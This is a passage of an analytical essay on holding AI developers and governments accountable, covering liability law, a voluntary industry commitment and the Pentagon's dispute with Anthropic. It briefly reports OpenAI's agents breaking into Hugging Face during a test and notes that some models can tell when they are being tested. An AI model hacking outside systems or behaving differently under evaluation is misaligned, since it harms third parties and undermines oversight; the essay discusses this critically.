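Under *strict liability*, whoever causes harm must pay for it, however careful they were. Courts have long applied this rule to people who keep tigers or use explosives.

In 1972 the American legal scholar George Fletcher gave a reason for a stricter standard that fits Lazar's narrow definition of power as one-way control. Two drivers on the same road endanger each other about equally, so it is fair for each to pay only for harm caused by carelessness. A pilot whose plane falls on a house has endangered the people inside, who never endangered the pilot. Hugging Face's engineers were in the same position as the people in the house, because they had no agents that might have accidentally broken into OpenAI.

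Strict liability also affects how often companies do dangerous things, which negligence law mostly leaves to them. Suppose a developer has taken every precaution that Hand's test requires, but an experiment still has a 0.1% chance of doing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, and the experiment is worth $4 million to the developer. The developer would run it under negligence law, because it wouldn't have to pay for an accident, but not under strict liability, because it would expect to lose $6 million.

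The same rule might stop an experiment that everybody would want. If a test would reveal a weakness that hospitals could then protect themselves against, most of its value would go to people who do not pay the developer. Governments therefore have a reason to fund some of this research, and perhaps to share its risks, but it is not obvious that Hugging Face should have to subsidise it.

### Harms too large to pay for

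Neither rule works well when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A developer that can pay at most $100 billion would lose no more from a $10 trillion accident than from a $100 billion one. A start-up has even less to lose, so liability deters poor companies least, however dangerous their models are.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when a smaller accident reveals that a developer risked a catastrophe, courts could make the developer pay for that risk through *punitive damages*, money that a defendant pays in addition to compensation. The developer would pay before any catastrophe happened, because afterwards it might be insolvent or there might be no court left to hear the case.

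For example, suppose a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million. Since the company can pay only $100 billion, it expects to pay just $1 million of this, and the other $99 million is somebody else's problem. Suppose the project also has a 1% chance of a smaller accident, from the same kind of failure, that does $10 million of damage. To make the company take account of the missing $99 million, a court would have to charge it, after the smaller accident,

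$99 million ÷ 1% = $9.9 billion

in punitive damages, on top of $10 million in compensation. The company then has a good reason to make the whole project safer before either accident happens.

The Hugging Face break-in looks like the sort of accident Weil has in mind. It was small enough for OpenAI to pay for, and a similar loss of control could do much more harm elsewhere. But the proposal would require big changes in the law. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and the award in the example is 990 times the compensation.

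The size of the award also depends on a guess about how likely a catastrophe was. If the jury put the chance at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000, the punitive damages would fall from $9.9 billion to $990 million. Expert witnesses could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten. Still, charging nothing for the risk, as happens now, is also a guess, and surely a worse one. A more practical objection is that a catastrophe may happen without a smaller accident first, and then Weil's damages would never be owed. He therefore also supports making developers buy insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them in advance.

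### A "morally binding" promise

The White House chose a faster and much gentler approach. On 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI announced the break-in, President Donald Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which belongs to SpaceX) signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It has four points:

- Each company will adopt controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
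- It will give an internal team enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems.
- Outside auditors will assess the company.
- An independent committee of its board will review the results.

The first announcement gave no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House published some on 3 December. By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

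The agreement also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step but notes that it leaves questions open. The agreement's main advantage is speed. Congress is deadlocked and a lawsuit can take years, but a company can set up a safety team in a few weeks. The six signatories are also the right companies to ask, because few others could train models this powerful.

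The promises might gain some legal force indirectly. A company that publicly signed them and then ignored them could be accused of misleading people about its safety, as California has accused OpenAI of doing. A court in a negligence case could also treat the promises as evidence of what a reasonable developer does, though *T.J. Hooper* implies that keeping them would not prove that a company had been careful enough.

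The value of an audit depends on the auditor, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work for companies that sell audits, so they would gain from rules that favour established firms, but the Enron case supports their concerns. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for services other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board that inspects the auditors of listed companies and can punish them.

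Even an honest auditor usually examines only what the client asks about, and Loblaw's auditor had never agreed to check the structure of Rana Plaza. The clothing brands' Accord was voluntary, like the Joint Commitment, but its published inspections and binding arbitration made it much stronger. Workers' representatives also helped run the Accord, while the Joint Commitment gives companies like Hugging Face no comparable role.

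### Anthropic's dropped commitment

Companies can also make promises on their own, and withdraw them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments no longer made sense when competitors were racing ahead.

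On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers say Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and they also cite the February decision. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

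Anthropic's reason is serious, because a pause does less good if rivals will build the same system a month later, just as a bystander at the pond has less to do if somebody else is about to rescue the child. But it doesn't settle whether Anthropic may build something dangerous. Andrew Fastow's company would have found another finance chief, and that did not excuse him. If Anthropic believed that a particular model was likely to cause a disaster, a rival's willingness to build it would be a poor defence.

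The better version of Anthropic's argument is that a safety-minded company at the front can discover risks, influence laws and show others how to work carefully. This may be true, but it is also what each leading company would find most convenient to believe, so outsiders have good reason to ask for evidence. The argument also supports a conditional promise better than no promise. A developer could promise to pause if its main rivals did the same and let inspectors check. Six companies are few enough to negotiate this, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued more prominently than anyone else in the industry for slowing down.

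It would be odd, though, to blame Anthropic more than companies that never made such a promise. Breaking a commitment is a fault when others have relied on it, as some employees and customers presumably did. But if critics punish only the companies that once promised more, they give developers a reason to promise little, just as SB 53 does.

### Who can insist on an answer?

Bovens's model asks whether a forum can question an actor and whether consequences may follow. The arrangements differ a great deal on both points:

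| | Who can demand an explanation? | What can follow? |
|---|---|---|
| California's suit | The attorney general, by subpoena, and the court | Court orders, penalties, loss of profits |
| Negligence or strict liability | Victims who sue, through the court | Compensation |
| Weil's proposal | The same | Compensation and possibly billions in punitive damages |
| Joint Commitment | Auditors the company hires and a committee of its own board | Whatever the company or its board decides |
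| Statement on Anthropic | Anybody can ask, but nobody can insist | Lost reputation, staff or investors |

The courts are the only real forum here, but a right to an answer does not guarantee one. California alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively and will continue to do so. If the state is right, a very powerful company could resist an official forum for months, as Grant and Keohane would expect. Unlike an auditor, a judge can order the company to produce the documents and punish it for refusing.

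The suit also represents only some of the people the agents affected. Bonta acts for the people of California, who elected him. The patients whose records were in the foreign health database had no vote there and might struggle to sue. Private lawsuits could help some of the people the suit leaves out, but only those who discover that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

Damage to reputation is a weaker sanction than a court order, although it may matter more than usual to a company about to sell shares to the public. It works best when outsiders have reliable information, and the Joint Commitment could provide some if the auditors had to publish their findings or send them to the state attorneys general. Outsiders could then see which companies had kept their promises, and a board committee that received a bad report would find it much harder to do nothing.

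## The US government and Anthropic: holding the regulator to account

Most of the bodies that can make an AI developer explain itself are part of a government, and the US government is far more powerful than any developer. In 2026 it used its power against Anthropic twice. The Pentagon labelled the company a risk to national security after the two failed to agree on a contract, and the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for nearly three weeks. Only the Pentagon had to defend its decision in court, so comparing the two cases helps to show what difference judicial review makes.

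### Two red lines

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's new name for the Secretary of Defense), ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions.

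The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

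Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and signed a formal designation on 3 March.

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, and that lawmakers had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what was possible. For example, officials may be allowed to look at many scattered records about a person, but until recently nobody had time to piece them together for the whole population. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

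The Pentagon argued that it could not trust Anthropic. In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that the company might alter or disable Claude during a war. Michael later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

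The general worry is reasonable, because soldiers need to know that their equipment will work. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. But there was little evidence that Anthropic could do what Michael feared. It cannot see the Pentagon's instructions to Claude, and it cannot change or switch off a model the Pentagon has installed. It can only train a new version, which the Pentagon tests before using.

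A hidden fault in a new version is a more realistic danger, since some models can tell when they are being tested and Anthropic's former policy allowed the company to secretly give some users worse answers. However, any developer could hide a fault in a model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

### One dispute in two courts

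The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin considered the older law, which deals with the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. On 27 August she ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition, that the government had punished the company for its speech, and that the company should have had a chance to respond beforehand. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but found that the law did not let Hegseth forbid defence contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work.

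Lin relied partly on the government's own words. Michael complained in his memo that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. But on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, he emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here", which makes it hard to believe that he saw Anthropic as a saboteur.

The federal appeals court in Washington considered a broader 2018 law and upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both sides. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, read the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, however good their intentions. He reasoned that Claude might not change once installed, but the Pentagon would need new versions, which Anthropic would shape through training. Katsas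 also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she thought the word referred to deceptive conduct, not to a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

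Henderson's reading seems better. A caterer whose contract says he won't serve alcohol has not sabotaged the party, even if the host would be furious to discover this on the night. The majority could reply that the Pentagon also has to worry about its future needs, but it can deal with that by finding another supplier.

The two rulings can both be right about the law, because they apply different statutes, but they give conflicting accounts of the Pentagon's motives. Hegseth's deadline was about the contract, which supports Katsas's account, while the complaints about the press support Lin's. The best test would be how the Pentagon treated a company that quietly refused the same terms, but Hegseth told Anthropic that no other supplier had raised the same concerns.

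The majority is less convincing on the missing hearing. It held that the Pentagon's failure to hear Anthropic first had done no harm, because the company objected afterwards and Hegseth rejected its objections in June. But Hegseth had announced on 27 February that his decision was final, so Anthropic was asking him to admit a very public mistake. The company would have had a better chance if it had been heard before the announcement, or by someone else.

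On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

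### Nineteen days without Fable

The Commerce Department's intervention began with an order on 2 June, in which Trump called for a voluntary framework. Under it, developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licensing, which seemed to rule out such an intervention.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export powers to tell Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*). The department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, and the models returned on 1 July.

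On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". The government approved a general release on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

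In that article, Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law from Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June. The government reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In a later Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The administration was still refusing to release information in early November, according to The Information.

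"Licensing" is a fair description even though no published rule requires a licence. If an inspector closes a restaurant and the owner next door doesn't know why, that owner will ask the inspector before changing the menu. In Pettit's terms, the inspector dominates the owner, even without ever visiting again.

The government may still have been right to intervene. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that another administration might have done the same. If officials had good evidence that Fable 5 would help criminals break into hospitals' computers, the capacity principle would give them a duty to act. But the public has seen too little of the evidence to judge whether it was good.

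A rule requiring approval before release also doesn't cover how developers use models internally. It would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them in an internal test.

### Should an elected government have the last word?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and said that the president and the American people should control the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The argument goes roughly like this:

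1. Somebody must have the final say over how a country's armed forces fight.
2. The public should be able to remove whoever has it.
3. Voters can remove a government, but they cannot remove the head of a company.
4. So the government should have the final say.

This is a strong argument, and the East India Company shows what can happen when a business makes decisions about war. But the argument applies only to control of the armed forces. It does not imply that a government may make any company supply whatever it wants, or ruin a company for refusing. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that he had plenty of other suppliers, so the company's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from doing anything.

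The answer might be different if Claude were the only system that could detect an incoming missile. Refusing to supply it would then come close to a veto, and the government would have a much better case for compelling Anthropic to provide it, with fair payment and under a law Congress had passed for such emergencies.

The third premise also needs qualifying. Trump cannot stand for a third term, so voters can punish his party but cannot vote him out. They also have to judge everything a government does with a single vote, and the voter in Ohio may have chosen Bush because of taxes. And they can hardly judge an AI framework they are not allowed to read. Elections are a good reason to let a government decide, but they are too rare and general to be the only check on it.

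### What the government owes a company

Anthropic feared that the designation and the ban on dealing with contractors would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. Anthropic is very powerful, but it had no comparable way to hurt the Pentagon, because its power over the government was mostly the ability to withhold a product. On fiduciary theories of the state, a government must use its power on behalf of the people under it, presumably including those who run companies it dislikes.

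This supports requiring the government at least to publish its rules, give reasons for its decisions and allow appeals. Companies cannot follow rules they have not seen. Reasons let outsiders check whether the government treats similar companies alike, and appeals let someone other than the original decision-maker correct mistakes. A parking inspector has these duties too, but they matter more when a wrong decision could ruin a company or leave millions of people without a service.

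The June restrictions did badly by this standard. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, calling the process for approving models "opaque, almost vibes-based". Conner imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while refusing it to the Democratic National Committee. He does not claim that this has happened, but if it did under a secret system, outsiders might never find out.

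Officials have one good reason for some secrecy, since publishing their exact tests would help developers train models to pass them. But the government could keep its test questions secret while publishing which models it tests, who decides and how long they have, just as learner drivers know the standard they have to meet but not which route the examiner will choose. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* also objects that most employees of AI developers have no security clearance. If the details are classified, many of the people who have to follow the framework may not be allowed to read it.

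Emergencies are harder, because officials who discover a serious and urgent danger have no time to hold a hearing before they act. They could act at once and explain their decision within days, and any restriction they impose could end automatically unless somebody independent renewed it.

### Who guards the guardians?

Despite his dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei argued in 2026 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. This is consistent with refusing Hegseth's terms, because the authority to stop a company from releasing an unsafe product does not include the authority to make it provide a service.

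The case for such a power is strong, because a developer keeps most of the profit from releasing a model while other people bear much of the risk. A government can also restrain every developer in its territory at once, which partly addresses Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment to pause.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, objects that no one oversees the regulators. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly argues that any regulatory choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration. "Inevitably" is too strong, since regulators approve medicines every week without obvious political favouritism. But the government's treatment of Anthropic makes the danger plausible.

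The objection applies to the companies as well. If no government can block a release, a few executives whom the public cannot remove make the decision. Sacks might answer that competitors and customers hold a company to account, and they do give it a reason to make a good product. But they do much less to protect a hospital when attackers use the company's model against its computers, because the hospital may have no dealings with the company.

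Denying officials one legal power also may not stop them from controlling companies by other means. Just Security predicted that the courts would quickly stop any attempt to require permits without a plausible basis in law. The government instead used export controls, and Anthropic got its models back by agreeing to safeguards. A company losing money every day has a strong reason to settle before a judge can rule.

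The James Madison Institute wants developers to voluntarily share new models with a government testing centre a few weeks before release. This would work well with cooperative companies but would not help if a developer ignored a serious warning. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Conner's approach seems better. For example, a law might let officials block a model for 30 days on published grounds and require a judge's approval for anything longer. This could leave the president with less discretion than he had in June.

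### Lazar's tests, applied to both sides

Both sides had at least one good purpose, so Lazar's test of what power is for does not clearly distinguish them. The Pentagon wanted equipment it could rely on. If Judge Lin is right, it also wanted to make an example of a critic, which is not a legitimate aim. Anthropic wanted to keep an unreliable model out of autonomous weapons and to prevent mass surveillance. A reputation for caution may also help it attract customers and staff, but that does not make its purposes bad.

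The Pentagon handled its power much worse than Anthropic did. Hegseth announced the punishment before anybody had written the formal justification, and Lin found no record of the milder measures that the law required Hegseth to consider. Anthropic wrote its restrictions into the contract, so the Pentagon could see them, argue about them or choose another supplier. If Anthropic expected officers to call for permission during an operation, that would have been a serious fault, because they would have depended on one executive's judgement. Ordinary users also have far less chance than the Pentagon to contest Anthropic's rules.

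The Pentagon has a better claim than Anthropic to decide how the United States fights, but that claim does not extend to whether a company that makes army boots may use Claude for its accounts. Anthropic may refuse a sale, like any other seller, but nobody authorised it to decide how much surveillance Americans should live under. This objection is minor as long as the Pentagon can buy a similar model elsewhere. It would become serious if every capable developer adopted the same red line, because a handful of companies would in effect be making law.

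The Pentagon could have avoided its worst failure by following a fair procedure, without changing its decision on the contract. However well Anthropic behaves, it has no authority to decide what the government may do to its citizens, because only an elected legislature can make that decision.

### Who left the decision to whom?

The United States divides power among the president, Congress, the courts and the states partly so that each can restrain the others. The courts did some of this when Lin suspended the government's measures in March, well before her final ruling, and made officials produce their evidence. By August, officials had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after the Pentagon installed it. Outsiders could also take part, and former military officers, Catholic theologians and employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google were among those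 who filed arguments in its support. The government and Anthropic settled the June restrictions between themselves, with no comparable court scrutiny or outside participation.

But the appeals court also gave the Pentagon a lot of discretion. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, contrasting the financial harm to "a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war. In September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it held that the Secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology. Some deference is sensible, because judges know less about war than the Pentagon does. But deference is harder to defend when the question is whether an official acted out of spite, which judges regularly decide.

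Congress made the least use of its power. It could have passed a law saying whether the military may use AI to watch Americans on a large scale or to kill without a human decision. It had not, so an under secretary and a chief executive were negotiating these questions by email. "Any lawful use" is reassuring only if the law has kept up with the technology. The appeals court could then point to the broad wording Congress chose in 2018, and members of Congress could wait for the courts to settle the matter.

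The states could do little because they cannot overrule the Pentagon or the Commerce Department. They have been a more useful check on developers, as California's suit against OpenAI shows.

So dividing power improved accountability where a judge was willing to examine the facts, but did little where one body could leave the decision to another. People in the experiment similarly escaped most of the punishment for an unfair choice by delegating it. Giving each body a specific task and a deadline would make it harder to avoid a decision. For instance, if a restriction on a model expired after 30 days unless a judge approved it, the judge would have to decide.

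### People without a vote

The June restrictions officially targeted foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections. The Brennan Center (2026) called them a "chaotic federal ban". If Anthropic could have identified its users' nationalities, Americans would have kept their access, and the government would probably have felt less pressure to lift the controls. An engineer in Nairobi whose business depended on Fable 5 could then have lost access for much longer.

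Anthropic's red lines did not protect foreigners equally either. They banned mass surveillance of Americans but not of foreigners. The limit on autonomous weapons would protect people abroad, but Anthropic could give it up in the next contract without asking them. Under Grant and Keohane's delegation model, the Pentagon answers to Americans and Anthropic to its shareholders, so neither has to answer to the engineer. Under their participation model, both should answer to her in some way, though it would be absurd to give everyone in the world a vote on American military contracts.

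A right to comment is more realistic. US agencies often publish a draft regulation and invite comments from anybody, including foreigners, before making it final. The government might use the exceptions for military and foreign affairs here, but it could still choose to publish a draft of its framework. The engineer could then explain what a sudden ban would do to her customers, and officials might think of giving notice or exempting existing users.

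Other proposals would give a group of ordinary people time to study the subject. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI model. The Collective Intelligence Project has since consulted people in dozens of countries about AI. Some reformers would go further and choose a citizens' assembly by lot, perhaps from around the world, to hear experts and recommend rules.

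The assembly's recommendations would not make a government or a company accountable in Bovens's sense, because either could ignore them. The assembly would have more influence if officials and developers had to reply to it publicly, in writing and by a fixed date. It could also ask them to explain past decisions, such as the Commerce Department's choice to cut off every foreigner instead of restricting the features it thought dangerous.
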